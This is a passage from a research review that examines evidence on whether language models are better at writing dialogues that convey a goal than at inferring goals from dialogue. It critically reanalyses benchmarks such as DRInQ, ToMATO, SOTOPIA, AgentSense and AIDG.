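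The answer options alone can reveal the goal. If the true goal is always the most specific one, a reader can choose "borrow the car" over "chat" and "be friendly" without reading the dialogue. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to choose answers without seeing the questions. It got 39% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options, it got 41%, where chance is 10%. Round trips run the same risk if a model writes the wrong options. A simple remedy is to show some readers the options without the dialogue and use their score as the baseline.

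Free-form answers avoid these shortcuts and test whether the solver can think of the goal itself. But someone has to decide whether "she needs a lift" is close enough to "borrow the car". A model can grade such answers much more reliably if it is given the correct one. In Chandak and colleagues' test on mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3's verdicts agreed with the truth at 0.98, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, when it had the reference answer, and at 0.72 when it did not. Goals have fuzzier boundaries than mathematical answers, so people should still check a sample of the grades.

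A grader may also be lenient with its own answers. Model A might accept "she needs transport" from itself but reject an equally vague answer from model B. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this bias even when graders used explicit criteria, and more of it when they recognised an output as their own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early measures confused this bias with quality, since a model that gives better answers should rate them higher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, avoids this problem by comparing the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the rank the same answer gets from outside judges. Researchers running a round trip could do the same by having several models grade every free answer.

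### Models reading their own text

A model might habitually signal a hidden request by having the speaker ask about a repair, and then look for the same cue when it infers a speaker's goal. Its score on its own dialogues would then overstate how well it infers goals from dialogues written by others, and make the asymmetry look smaller than it is.

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this sort of advantage by having seven models write tests, then take their own and one another's. Relative to their standing on tests written by people, models scored higher on their own tests, by about 10% of the average score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding. Most of the effect came from wrong answer keys. A model would mark a wrong answer as correct, then make the same mistake when it took the test. Familiar topics and style contributed much less. This bias is less of a concern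 for round trips, where the researchers assign the goal and the model doesn't write an answer key. The problem returns if the model also writes out what the speaker "really meant" and that text is used as the correct answer.

A model's advantage on test material it wrote grows when it also does the grading. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied translation into English from four languages with little training data. It compared ranks because the quality scores were on different scales. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each ranked 0.09 to 0.24 of a place higher on source texts they had written than on the others' texts. When each model also did the grading, the advantage rose to between 0.26 and 0.55 of a place, and every model ranked itself first. The researchers attribute much of this to repetitive writing in languages the models know poorly,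 so the advantage may be smaller for English dialogues.

### Agreement between a model's own answers

A different line of work measures the *generator-validator gap*, the mismatch between the answers a model gives and the answers it accepts when asked whether they are right. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) give the example of Gemma 2 2B, a small model that ranks "fruit" as the most likely word after "Olives are a kind of" but answers no when asked whether olives are fruit. Earlier work checked only whether a model accepted its own top answers. *RankAlign* takes a whole set of candidate answers and correlates how strongly the model favours each one as a generator with how strongly it favours it as a validator. For category questions like the olive example, the correlation was 0.76.

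Some of the mismatch is an artefact. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are equally correct, but a sensible generator says the common phrase more often. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, work out how the two roles should relate in an agent with consistent beliefs. For an answer *y*, and up to a factor that they take to be close to 1, the validator's odds should be

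P(valid) / P(invalid) ≈ P(*y* | asked for a correct answer) / P(*y* | asked for an incorrect answer)

The denominator corrects for how common *y* is. A simpler version divides by P(*y*), the probability of the answer without any question. This version raised the correlation between the two roles from 0.16 to 0.44 on a test of following instructions, without any training, but lowered it from 0.34 to 0.22 on a coding test.

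The raw likelihood of a dialogue d under a goal g mostly reflects how ordinary the conversation is. The simpler correction is to divide it by the dialogue's overall probability. By Bayes' rule, the result, P(d | g) / P(d), equals P(g | d) / P(g), the factor by which the dialogue should raise the reader's belief in that goal.

However, consistency is a poor substitute for a round trip with human readers. If a model tries to write a dialogue about borrowing, produces what anyone would call small talk, and then reads it as small talk, it is inconsistent even though it read the dialogue correctly. A model can also write badly and still be consistent, if it signals the goal in a way that only it recognises. Training for consistency can also reduce accuracy. *RankAlign*'s method raised the correlation on category questions from 0.76 to 0.94, but the validator's ability to tell right answers from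 wrong ones fell from 97.0 to 93.5, on a scale where 50 is chance.

### What each design can establish

A round trip with human readers is the only common design that can trace an individual error to the writer or the reader. Adding human writers lets it test the full definition of the asymmetry. Researchers can also use it to link the two skills item by item, much as Sieker and Zarrieß compared models' success as speakers on items the models had judged correctly and incorrectly. Its weakness is that a dialogue written to order for a single goal may be tidier than real conversation.

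In a game with swapped roles, a model gives clues in some rounds and interprets them in others. The reader's success determines the score for both roles, so writing and reading are measured on the same scale. But either player could be responsible for a failed round. Researchers can separate the two players' contributions by pairing each player with many partners, or by using a rating system that estimates skill in each role. Games also test only a narrow kind of communication, so a player who hints well at a number may still be bad at disguising a request.

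Reading-only benchmarks are the best evidence about how models will read their users, because they can use conversations between real people. Like Fuse, they can show that a model reads worse than people do, but not that it reads worse than it writes. The speakers are seldom available to say what they wanted, so the answer treated as correct is usually the one onlookers agree on.

Measuring a model's likelihoods or activations can reveal information about the goal that its answer left out. These measurements don't show how well people would have done on the same task. A probe may also detect information that the model never uses, so a successful probe does not by itself explain why the answer was wrong.

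## Tests on scenarios and dialogues that models wrote

*The Generative AI Paradox* was an early test of whether models write better than they understand. It measures understanding in two ways. In *selective evaluation*, a model answers a question in its own words and then, in a separate run, tries to pick the right answer from a list. In *interrogative evaluation*, it writes a text and then answers questions about that text.

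The selective tests used 13 language datasets, including three in which the task was to continue a dialogue or answer questions about one. Paid workers judged whether answers written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people were correct. Workers also took the multiple-choice versions. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but lost to them at choosing answers. Both models did so on seven.

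This is fairly good evidence for the paradox, since people were worse than the models at writing but better at choosing. However, nobody tested the same individuals on both tasks, and the human score for choosing was a majority vote of three workers. A single person might score lower.

Writing style may also have contributed to GPT-4's poor performance at telling the right summary from subtly wrong ones. To make the wrong options, the researchers swapped names or similar details in the source article and had GPT-4 summarise the altered version. GPT-4 then had to choose a person's summary over false ones in its own style. Workers in the same study often preferred GPT-4's answers to people's for their length and elegance, and GPT-4 may have favoured its own summaries for the same reasons.

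In one interrogative test that comes close to authoring, the model received a line of dialogue, wrote the conversation leading up to it, and then had to pick that line out of several. Across the interrogative tests, both models often gave wrong answers about texts that workers had approved, and people did better on the same texts. But a reader can sometimes match a line to a conversation by topic alone, without working out what anyone wants.

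The researchers also questioned GPT-4 about its own stories. In one, three friends build a house after years of saving money and sketching designs. GPT-4 answered that Bob, the architect, had sketched the house once, and the researchers counted this as an error because he must have drawn other designs in those years. But the story describes only one sketch of the house, so a human reader might well give the same answer. The researchers wrote these questions by hand and chose examples that GPT-4 got wrong, so the examples don't show how often it makes such mistakes.

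An appendix reports the opposite result for a task in which GPT-4 had to write text under exact constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the last. GPT-4 was often better at checking whether its text met the constraints than at meeting them. The researchers suggest that precise constraints are easier to judge. A speaker's goal usually can't be checked so simply.

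Later work mostly applied the comparison to factual questions and reasoning. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) describes a case where GPT-4 answered a question correctly but misjudged the same answer when grading it. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) had models choose among their own answers. In 54 of 56 experiments, choosing was not significantly more accurate than generating. That is weak evidence that the two are equal, and the strongest models, including GPT-4 Turbo, were slightly better at choosing than generating on nearly every task.

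*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) found that seven models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after a correct definition, they often failed to recognise examples of the concept, write new ones or edit them. Such a model might explain well what a hidden request is and still be poor at both writing and spotting one.

### How GPT-4o wrote the DRInQ items

Arai and Ren applied the comparison to what speakers mean. Their benchmark, DRInQ, keeps a question fixed and varies the situation, so the wording alone cannot reveal what the speaker means. For example, "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a stern father asks his daughter while she is playing a video game, but when a panicked student asks her classmates, it means that she hasn't done hers.

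GPT-4o produced most of the material, in four steps:

1. Arai and Ren chose 30 everyday questions by hand, and GPT-4o expanded them to 300. Each question also received a default meaning, the one it would have without any context.
2. The researchers drew up 23 intent labels, such as *request*, *promise*, *warn* and *insult*. These come from speech act theory, which classifies utterances by what the speaker is doing in making them. For each question, they gave priority to intents far from the default meaning.
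3. For each pairing of a question with an intent, GPT-4o wrote three contexts, each with an "implied comment" that spelled out the meaning. The prompt told it to make the intent obvious without describing the speaker's inner hopes. It could decline if the question could hardly serve that intent.
4. Each test item offered five options: GPT-4o's comment for that context, the default meaning and three of its comments for other intents.

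The researchers then showed items to 62 annotators and kept the 819 on which at least four out of five chose the same option. That option became the correct answer, whether or not GPT-4o had intended it. From these they selected 400 hard items, judging an item hard if annotators disagreed with a model's answer or with GPT-4o's original label.

### What the hard-set scores measure

Twelve models took the hard set, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that required an explanation before the answer. Guessing would score 0.20.

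| Reader | Plain prompt | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.45 | 0.43 |
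| Average annotator | 0.88 | – |

The paper's introduction lists GPT-4o as the best model, with 76% on the hard set, but the results table shows it at 62%, behind o3. The table is the safer source because it gives results from repeated runs for every model.

The hard-set scores don't support Arai and Ren's claim that models often fail to recover the intended meaning. GPT-4o wrote each context to convey a meaning, but the annotators' answer, which counts as correct, matched GPT-4o's original comment on only 27% of the hard items. A model that always recovered the intended meaning would therefore score 27%, well below every model in the table. GPT-4o itself scored 62%, so on at least 35% of the hard items it must have chosen the annotators' answer rather than the meaning it originally wrote the context to convey.

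The same problem affects the whole validated set, though less severely. There the annotators agreed with GPT-4o's original comment on 67% of items, while GPT-4o scored 82%. (Agreement on the easier items was 94%. With 400 hard items at 27%, the overall figure should be about 61%, so one of these percentages may refer to a slightly different set of items.)

Many of these mismatches are better described as writing failures. If four people in five choose a different meaning from the one GPT-4o was given, the context didn't convey the intent, though the prompt asked for it to be obvious. In an ordinary sample, this happened on about 19% of items. GPT-4o conveyed insults and rhetorical comments best, with agreement near 90%, and did worse with offers and requests. Ruth's attempt to borrow the car, a request, would be among the harder kinds.

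The hard set also widens the gap between models and people, since the researchers chose items partly because a model disagreed with the annotators. At least four in five annotators chose the correct answer on every item, so the human average could not have been below 80% if the researchers calculated it from those same votes.

GPT-4o's 82% on the full set is a better measure of how far it falls short of the annotators than its score on the hard set. Arai and Ren report that 82% is still below the average annotator. If annotators agreed with the consensus about as often on the full set as on the hard one, the gap would be around 6 points, compared with 26 on the hard set. Even the full set contains more difficult items than an ordinary sample would.

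DRInQ therefore gives fair evidence that these models agree with people about what indirect questions mean somewhat less than people agree with each other. It doesn't show that the models read worse than they write, because Arai and Ren didn't score reading and writing on the same scale. To measure how well GPT-4o recovers its own meanings, they would have to score its answers against its original comments, on a sample not filtered for difficulty.

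The items are also single questions rather than conversations, and the scene description often includes a helpful word such as "timid" or "mockingly", which a transcript of Ruth and Dan would lack.

### Errors, prompts and human writers

Arai and Ren identify two common errors. The first is reading hostility into a remark. In one example, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" Annotators took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

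The second error is giving too much weight to a detail. A parent who had ignored a child's earlier request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" Annotators thought the parent just wanted the music quieter, but a model chose "I apologize for not considering your love for music."

That apology fits its context so closely that it is very probably the comment GPT-4o originally wrote. Arai and Ren acknowledge that in some errors of this kind the original comment is compatible with the context but needs assumptions that people don't usually make. In such cases the model may have found exactly what the author put there and been marked wrong, although its answer would count as successful solving by the author's label.

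Both errors look like cases of inferring too much, but the test's design may encourage them. GPT-4o wrote the contexts to fit intents far from each question's default meaning, so a reader who expects a hidden meaning will often infer the intended one correctly. But the annotators seem to have read with everyday priors, and the scoring favors answers that match their reading.

The researchers tried four prompts on six GPT models. They discouraged inferences from incidental details in one, requested a charitable reading in another, and in a third had the model consider the question alone, then the context, then the options. The fourth combined all three. On the full set, GPT-5 Nano's score rose from 41% to 73% and GPT-5 Mini's from 71% to 81%, and the step-by-step prompt helped most. The larger models' scores hardly changed. If their errors came from lacking an instruction to read charitably,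 adding one should have helped, so these models may weigh the evidence differently from people.

Nano's improvement is harder to interpret. It initially scored 41% on the full set, lower than the 45% it scored on the hard items alone, which suggests that the two experiments used different basic prompts. Part of the gain may come from Nano handling the task's format better.

Arai and Ren also compared GPT-4o with human writers. Sixteen people wrote contexts and implied comments for 64 pairings of a question with an intent. Three people wrote for each pairing, which produced 192 contexts, and each took about two minutes on average. Other people then rated the human and GPT-4o contexts on five-point scales.

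The ratings largely overlapped for whether the context was sensible, changed the meaning of the question and supported the intent. People scored higher on "accuracy", which asked raters whether they would infer the intended comment from the question in that context. This is the closest measure to recoverability, but the raters could see the comment, and it is easier to recognise that a meaning fits than to work it out unaided.

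GPT-4o's contexts were more novel in 37% of comparisons and the human ones in 22%, with no clear preference in the rest. To make "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" an insult, a human writer had a husband ask his wife the question the day after a failed home-cooked meal. GPT-4o had an adult child ask it mockingly after seeing a parent's messy dining area. Arai and Ren point out that the husband's question could also be kind, so their example of human writing is less clear than GPT-4o's, although human writing was clearer on average.

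GPT-4o wrote roughly as well as these people, though slightly less clearly, and its interpretations agreed with the annotators' somewhat less than the annotators agreed with one another. The authoring-solving asymmetry predicts this pattern. But the writers and the annotators took different tests, and the size of GPT-4o's shortfall in reading depends heavily on which items one counts.

### ToMATO: dialogues with private thoughts

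*ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a model on whole conversations it wrote itself. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, played both characters. The scenarios came from SOTOPIA, a collection of social situations, such as persuading someone, in which each character has a goal. The researchers also gave each character a personality, for example agreeable but neurotic. Neither character could see the other's goal or personality.

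Before writing each line of dialogue, the model completed a character's private thought. The first character's thought began with "I think", "I will", "I want", "I feel" or "I know", depending on the conversation. The second character's thought was about the first, as in "I think that she will". The researchers removed these thoughts from the dialogue and used them as the correct answers to multiple-choice questions.

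In Ruth's case, the model might write the thought "I will find out whether the car runs before I ask for it" and then have her ask about the repair. The reader sees only the dialogue and must choose what she intended at that point. The three wrong options are the same character's other thoughts from the same conversation, so they are plausible in style and topic, and a reader who has grasped Ruth's overall goal could still choose a thought from the wrong moment.

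People checked the conversations, and the researchers dropped 5.8% as inconsistent or harmful. They kept a question only if most annotators and GPT-4o mini judged it valid. This left 753 conversations and about 5,400 questions. The researchers may have dropped many questions, since seven turns for each character would yield more than 10,000 candidates.

Nine models took the test. Llama 3 70B, which wrote the test, answered 76.0% correctly. The slightly newer Llama 3.1 70B scored 77.9%, GPT-4o mini 73.5% and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B 75.4%. People scored 87.3%, and a baseline that picked the option with the most words in common with the question scored 36.8%.

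The human and model totals aren't quite comparable, because the human total gives extra weight to questions about false beliefs, where one character misunderstands the other. On the ten main categories alone, people average about 90% and Llama 3 70B about 76%, so the gap is about 14 points rather than 11.

| | Llama 3 70B | People |
|---|---|---|
| What a character intends | 85.0 | 96.9 |
| What one character thinks the other intends | 71.2 | 93.8 |
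| The same, when that thought is mistaken | 57.4 | 78.1 |
| What a character wants | 86.1 | 93.8 |
| What a character knows | 73.5 | 96.9 |

People answered only 32 questions in each category, so the human score for each category is uncertain. They got 31 of the 32 intention questions right (96.9%), which is compatible with a true rate as low as about 84%. The overall difference is much more certain because it uses 480 human answers.

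These results are good evidence that Llama 3 70B understood the dialogues it wrote less well than people did. Having written them should have helped it, if anything, which is why Shinoda and colleagues warn that comparing Llama models with the others is unfair. Models still did worse than people after further training or when prompted to reason step by step.

Two features of the method could make the shortfall look larger than it is. First, the filter kept questions whose answers people had accepted, which favours human readers. GPT-4o mini also helped with the filtering and still scored only 73.5%, so accepting an answer must be considerably easier than finding it. Second, the researchers ran the open models in a compressed form to save memory, which may have reduced their accuracy.

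The filter also hides failures of writing. If Llama 3 70B often wrote a thought for a character and then a line that didn't reflect it, the filter would have removed most of the affected questions. ToMATO can therefore be used to compare readers on the remaining questions, but not to measure how well the model expressed its characters' thoughts in dialogue.

Llama 3 70B scored 83.4% on agreeable characters and 79.3% on disagreeable ones, and slightly lower on introverts than on extraverts. Perhaps the model understands introverts less well, or writes introverts who reveal less. The human results aren't broken down by personality, so they don't show which explanation is right.

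The study also compared what the second character thought about the first with what the first was actually thinking. Human judges found at least a partial misunderstanding in 51% of sampled cases when the characters could not see each other's thoughts, goals and personalities, and in 30.5% when they could. Hiding this information therefore added about 20 percentage points, but many of the apparent misunderstandings must have other causes, such as the two thoughts being about slightly different things.

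All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since, so the 14-point shortfall may be much smaller in current systems or gone. ToMATO's questions also concern a character's state of mind at one moment. A model could do badly on "what did Ruth intend when she asked about the repair?" and still correctly infer that she wanted the car.

### The missing multi-turn test

No known study has directly tested the authoring-solving asymmetry in conversation, which would require running the full round trip, with human readers, on multi-turn dialogues that a model wrote for assigned goals. A few studies have run parts of the round trip on other kinds of text.

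Tint, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *ExpressivityBench*, come closest to the design. A model writes a text that must convey a signal without mentioning it, such as a sad poem, a formal text message or a blog post by someone over thirty. If the signal's name appears, the model has to write again. A second model, which doesn't know the assignment, then picks the signal from a list. The study has nine such tasks and scores each one as

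N = I(s; ŝ) / H(s)

Here *s* is the assigned signal and *ŝ* is the reader's guess. H(s) is the uncertainty about the signal before the guess, and I(s; ŝ) is how much of that uncertainty the guess removes. A score of 1 means perfect communication and 0 means none. The scale is stricter than accuracy. With two equally common signals, a reader who is right 80% of the time gives an N of only about 0.28. But N would be 1 if the reader always mistook romance for thriller and thriller for romance, even though every guess was wrong.

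Tint and colleagues used GPT-4o as the reader because its choices matched people's most often, at 92%. They found that models conveyed emotion well but signalled social identity less well than human-written texts did. But the human texts came from existing datasets, and their writers weren't trying to convey the signal. For example, a blogger over thirty doesn't normally try to convey their age. The models were told to convey the signal, which makes their weakness at identity more striking and their success with emotion less impressive.

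GPT-4o is always the reader, so the scores measure only writing. If people and all seven models had also read every text, the study could have compared writing and reading on one scale. Even then, the results would only cover identifying the tone or author of single texts, and a speaker's goal can be harder to identify than either.

In one task from Ahuja and colleagues, a model writes a story with a hidden meaning that some readers should understand and others should miss. The best models succeeded only 22% of the time. A story that states its meaning outright fails, but the task is much stricter than one where a speaker hints at a goal that any attentive reader may find.

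Their reading results also suggest that background information matters. On allegories of historical events, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct interpretations rose from 26% to 73% under the most helpful conditions, which added information such as who had written the story and who was reading it. An author who invents Ruth may know that she is shy about asking favours, but the solver gets only her words. If human readers have some of that background, as a friend of Ruth's would, comparing the model with them is unfair unless it receives the same information.

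In a pilot reported in *Psychologically Potent, Computationally Invisible* (2026), posts that models wrote in the style of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, changed how readers felt they compared with others. But prompted models did not reliably detect the same quality in real posts, although it is learnable from the text. Real posts may be harder to judge than the models' own, so it remains open whether a model would recognise the effect in posts it wrote. A post's effect on a reader also differs from its writer's goal, since a post can make someone feel inferior without the writer intending that.

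ToMATO has much of the material for a direct test. Its characters were assigned goals before they spoke, and the researchers removed those goals from the text that readers see. New readers could name each character's goal for the whole conversation instead of a thought at one turn. The test would have to include conversations without applying the existing filter on individual thoughts, so that goals the dialogue didn't convey would count against the writer.

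## Tests in live conversation, where one side knows and the other must find out

Someone who writes the whole conversation between Ruth and Dan knows that she wants the car and can decide whether he will lend it. If one model plays Ruth and another plays Dan, the model playing Dan has to work out what Ruth wants while talking to her, and the model playing Ruth has to guess how Dan would react to a request. Comparing the two methods gives some idea of how much a writer gains from being told what a participant would have to infer.

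### One scriptwriter or two participants

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, made this comparison using SOTOPIA, the collection of social situations that also supplied ToMATO's scenarios. They produced conversations in three ways:

- In SCRIPT mode, one model sees both characters' goals and secrets and writes the whole conversation at once.
- In AGENTS mode, two copies of the model play one character each and take turns. Each copy sees only its own character's goal and secrets.
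- In MINDREADERS mode, the two copies also take turns, but each can see the other's goal and secrets.

GPT-4 then scored how far the characters had achieved their goals, from 0 to 10. Each figure below is an average over 450 conversations.

| Model | AGENTS | MINDREADERS | SCRIPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

Both models did worst when each participant knew only its own side. MINDREADERS mode helps to separate a scriptwriter's two advantages over a participant. Going from AGENTS to MINDREADERS adds knowledge of the other side, and going from MINDREADERS to SCRIPT adds control over what the other side does. For Mixtral, the added knowledge accounts for 0.81 of the 0.91-point difference between AGENTS and SCRIPT. For GPT-3.5, it accounts for only 0.50 of 1.49 points, so most of that model's gain came from writing both parts.

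Knowledge mattered most in a cooperative task, where two strangers at a party each have a list of their friends and try to find out whether they have one in common. MINDREADERS scored about as well as SCRIPT, and both beat AGENTS. On average, the mutual friend's name first came up 13% of the way through a script, against 39% of the way through a conversation between agents. In one script, Donovan soon asks whether Benjamin knows Jacob. Jacob is the last of five names on Donovan's list, and someone who hadn't seen Benjamin's list would have no reason to start with him.

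When the characters haggled over a price, MINDREADERS scored well below SCRIPT, even though the agents knew each other's goals. Scripts ended in a deal 94% of the time and conversations between agents 30% of the time. A scriptwriter can have the other character give way. The agents tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely, which may be sensible if the buyer's limit is below the seller's. A low goal score therefore doesn't establish that the agents misread each other.

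Graduate students who compared pairs of conversations also found the scripts substantially more natural than the agents' conversations, which were wordy. In one scenario, Naomi has been driving for five hours and wants Lena to take over. In the script, Naomi yawns and Lena notices. When separate agents play the scene, Naomi opens by explaining that she is tired and asking Lena to drive. Agents that could see each other's goals wrote in much the same way, so the stiffness probably comes from writing one turn at a time rather than from not knowing each other's goals.

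In a reading test built from generated dialogue, agents may state their goals too plainly, and scripts may contain hints that work only because the writer has already decided that the other character will take them.

Zhou and colleagues next tried to make single-character play more like the scripts by training GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripts that it had written for new scenarios. Its goal score when playing single characters rose from 6.95 to 7.93, still short of the scriptwriter's 8.44, and the judges no longer significantly preferred the scripts. The share of haggling scenes that ended in a deal rose from 30% to 93%, which the researchers attribute to an agreeable manner copied from the scripts rather than to better negotiating. They report that the trained model hardly improved in the party task. It had learned to suggest names early, but it had to guess them because it could not see the other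 list.

The scores by scenario in the paper's appendix contradict this last part. There, the trained model improves greatly at the party task, from 5.86 to 9.78, and gets worse at haggling. The overall scores are therefore safer evidence than the breakdown by scenario.

The experiment is good evidence that some of a writer's success comes from already having information that a participant lacks, as the probability argument for authoring being easier predicts. But people would presumably show a similar gap, since a screenwriter can write a smooth negotiation more easily than two strangers can conduct one. The experiment had no human participants or scriptwriters, so it cannot show that the gap is larger for models than for people. Both models are also several generations old.

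### Pursuing a goal and guessing a secret in the same conversation

In *AgentSense*, Mou, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured both skills within the same conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract 245 situations from film and television scripts such as *Friends*, replaced the original characters, and varied the cast to produce 1,225 scenarios. In each scenario, two or more agents talk for up to about 15 turns. Each agent has goals, and in 363 of the scenarios some also have private information and instructions to hide it.

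Afterwards, three judge models vote on whether each character achieved each goal. The agents then answer four-option multiple-choice questions about what the others were hiding. In the main experiment, the same model played every character. The table shows results, in percent, for six of the eleven models. The last column comes from a sample of 100 questions that the models answered before anyone had spoken.

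| Model | Goals achieved | Secrets identified | Secrets identified before talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 76.9 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 88.1 | 75.0 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 68.4 | 51 |
| Mistral 7B | 82.4 | 66.6 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.4 | 74.8 | 55 |
| Llama 2 70B | 45.5 | 36.8 | 40 |

Every model scored higher on goals than on secrets, but the two scores are on different scales, so it is more useful to compare how the models rank on each. Across all eleven models, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.96. Much of this comes from three Llama 2 models that did poorly on both, and among the other eight the correlation is only about 0.5. Qwen2.5 7B scored 5 points lower than GPT-3.5 on achieving goals but 6 points higher on identifying secrets. One model can therefore be better than another at one skill and worse at the other, though models that are good at one are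 usually good at both.

The scores for secrets are a weaker measure of how well a model infers from dialogue than they seem. GPT-4o could identify 62% of the secrets from the background alone, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the conversation added only about 15 points. The secrets it still missed may have been impossible to infer, because the other characters were trying to hide them. Mou and colleagues did not test whether people could infer them from the conversations.

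Mou and colleagues ran a small experiment in which five people took over one character in 20 tasks. When GPT-4o played the other characters, people achieved 87.5% of their goals, and GPT-4o achieved 80.8% in the same roles. But people identified 68.8% of the secrets, against GPT-4o's 77.1%. When GPT-3.5 played the other characters, people did better than it on both goals (83.3% against 72.9%) and secrets (77.9% against 68.8%). They suggest that GPT-3.5 tended to give away its characters' secrets.

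GPT-4o was worse than people at pursuing a goal in conversation but better at inferring what others were hiding, which is the opposite of an authoring-solving asymmetry. Twenty tasks are too few to establish this pattern, but they give reason not to assume that models that talk well must be unusually bad at working out what others know.

### AIDG and the advantage of holding a secret

*AIDG* (Sakhawat, Sadab and Shahriar, 2026) reports a much larger gap between the side that knows and the side that must find out. It measures this gap with two games designed for the purpose, in which a *holder* has a secret and a *seeker* tries to get it.

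The first game is a free conversation in which the holder keeps a plain fact secret, such as that the spare key is taped under the table. The holder may not lie, but it may be vague or change the subject. The seeker wins if the holder reveals or confirms the fact, and another model checks every turn for leaks. The seeker starts with a hypothesis about the secret in about half of these games and with nothing in the rest.

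The second game is a version of Twenty Questions. The secret is one of 100 everyday objects, such as a chair or a dolphin, and the holder may say only "yes", "no" or "maybe". The seeker may ask about categories and properties but not about a specific object, as in "Is it a chair?" It must make its one guess by turn 16.

Six models played in both roles: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 4 Maverick and the small Granite 3.3 8B.

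| Game | Games played | Won by the seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with a starting hypothesis | 146 | 21.9% |
| Conversation, without one | 143 | 3.5% |
| Twenty Questions | 150 | 14.7% |
| All games | 439 | 13.4% |

Sakhawat and colleagues concluded that models are substantially better at protecting information than at deducing it. The rules of the AIDG games don't support treating the holder of the information as an author and the seeker as a solver, so this result doesn't demonstrate the authoring-solving asymmetry.

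Holding a secret is close to the opposite of authoring, because the holder succeeds by saying nothing informative. A model could do very well as a holder by answering every question vaguely, which would make it fail as an author. The seeker's job also differs from solving, because a seeker must plan questions and can fail by asking bad ones even if it interprets every answer correctly.

In the games with a starting hypothesis, the prompt in the paper's appendix gives the seeker the exact secret and tells it to make the other player confirm it, so these games do not test deduction. A seeker that knows about the key might ask whether the tape left marks on the table, and the holder may need to recognise the question's purpose to resist. If either player is inferring intent, it is the holder, and holders won 78% of the time. The rise from 3.5% to 21.9% therefore shows that tricking someone into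 confirming a known fact is easier than discovering an unknown one, which would be true of people as well.

Without the hypothesis, the seeker's task is nearly impossible, because nothing suggests that the secret might be about a key, a broken chair or Fahim's glass of water, and the other player can steer the conversation elsewhere. Seekers won 5 of these 143 games (3.5%). A human seeker might win more, but the study had no human players, so it is unclear whether that rate is poor.

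Twenty Questions is the fairest of the three tests. In principle, seven good yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one object out of 100. But the seeker's prompt describes the secret only as a concrete physical object, so a seeker without the list must search a far larger set. The ban on direct guesses also removes the usual way of finishing the game.

That ban also decided many of the games. In 62 of the 150, or 41.3%, the seeker lost by breaking it. The paper's abstract describes this as 41.3% of failures, but it is the share of all games, and the share of the seekers' 128 losses is 48%. Rule-breaking varied enormously between models:

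| Seeker | Lost by breaking the rule | Won | Won, of games without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 32% | 35% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 28% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 32% | 12% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64% | 8% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 4% | 14% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 72% | 4% | 14% |

Each model played only 25 games as seeker, so the figures in the last column are rough. Still, most of the difference between DeepSeek and Gemini comes from whether they followed the rule, which has little to do with inference. A seeker that asks "Is it a chair?" may have deduced the right answer but put it in a forbidden form. Seekers won 25% of the games that had no violations.

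Sakhawat and colleagues also express the gap in Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, and report a 350-point advantage for the holder's role in free conversation. This mostly restates the win rate. If six identical models played a game that holders won 87% of the time, the ratings for the two roles would settle about 330 points apart, however good the models were. The gap therefore reflects the game at least as much as the models' skill. Differences between models in the same role are more informative, and they are large for seekers and tiny for holders.

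AgentSense suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the rules. In its matches between different models, the side trying to keep a secret succeeded in only about 20% to 35% of cases, because the other side just had to choose the secret from four options. Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim, in *AREG*, also found a defender's advantage in a game that requires no deduction, where one player tries to talk the other out of money.

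The revised version, retitled *AIDG* (2026), makes a more modest claim from the same 439 games. It presents the gap "not as a surprising finding" but as a consequence of what the two roles require. A holder can usually judge each question on its own, while a seeker's questions have to work together as a plan. This account is reasonable and no longer depends on models having a special weakness. The revision puts more weight on comparing how individual models fail as seekers.

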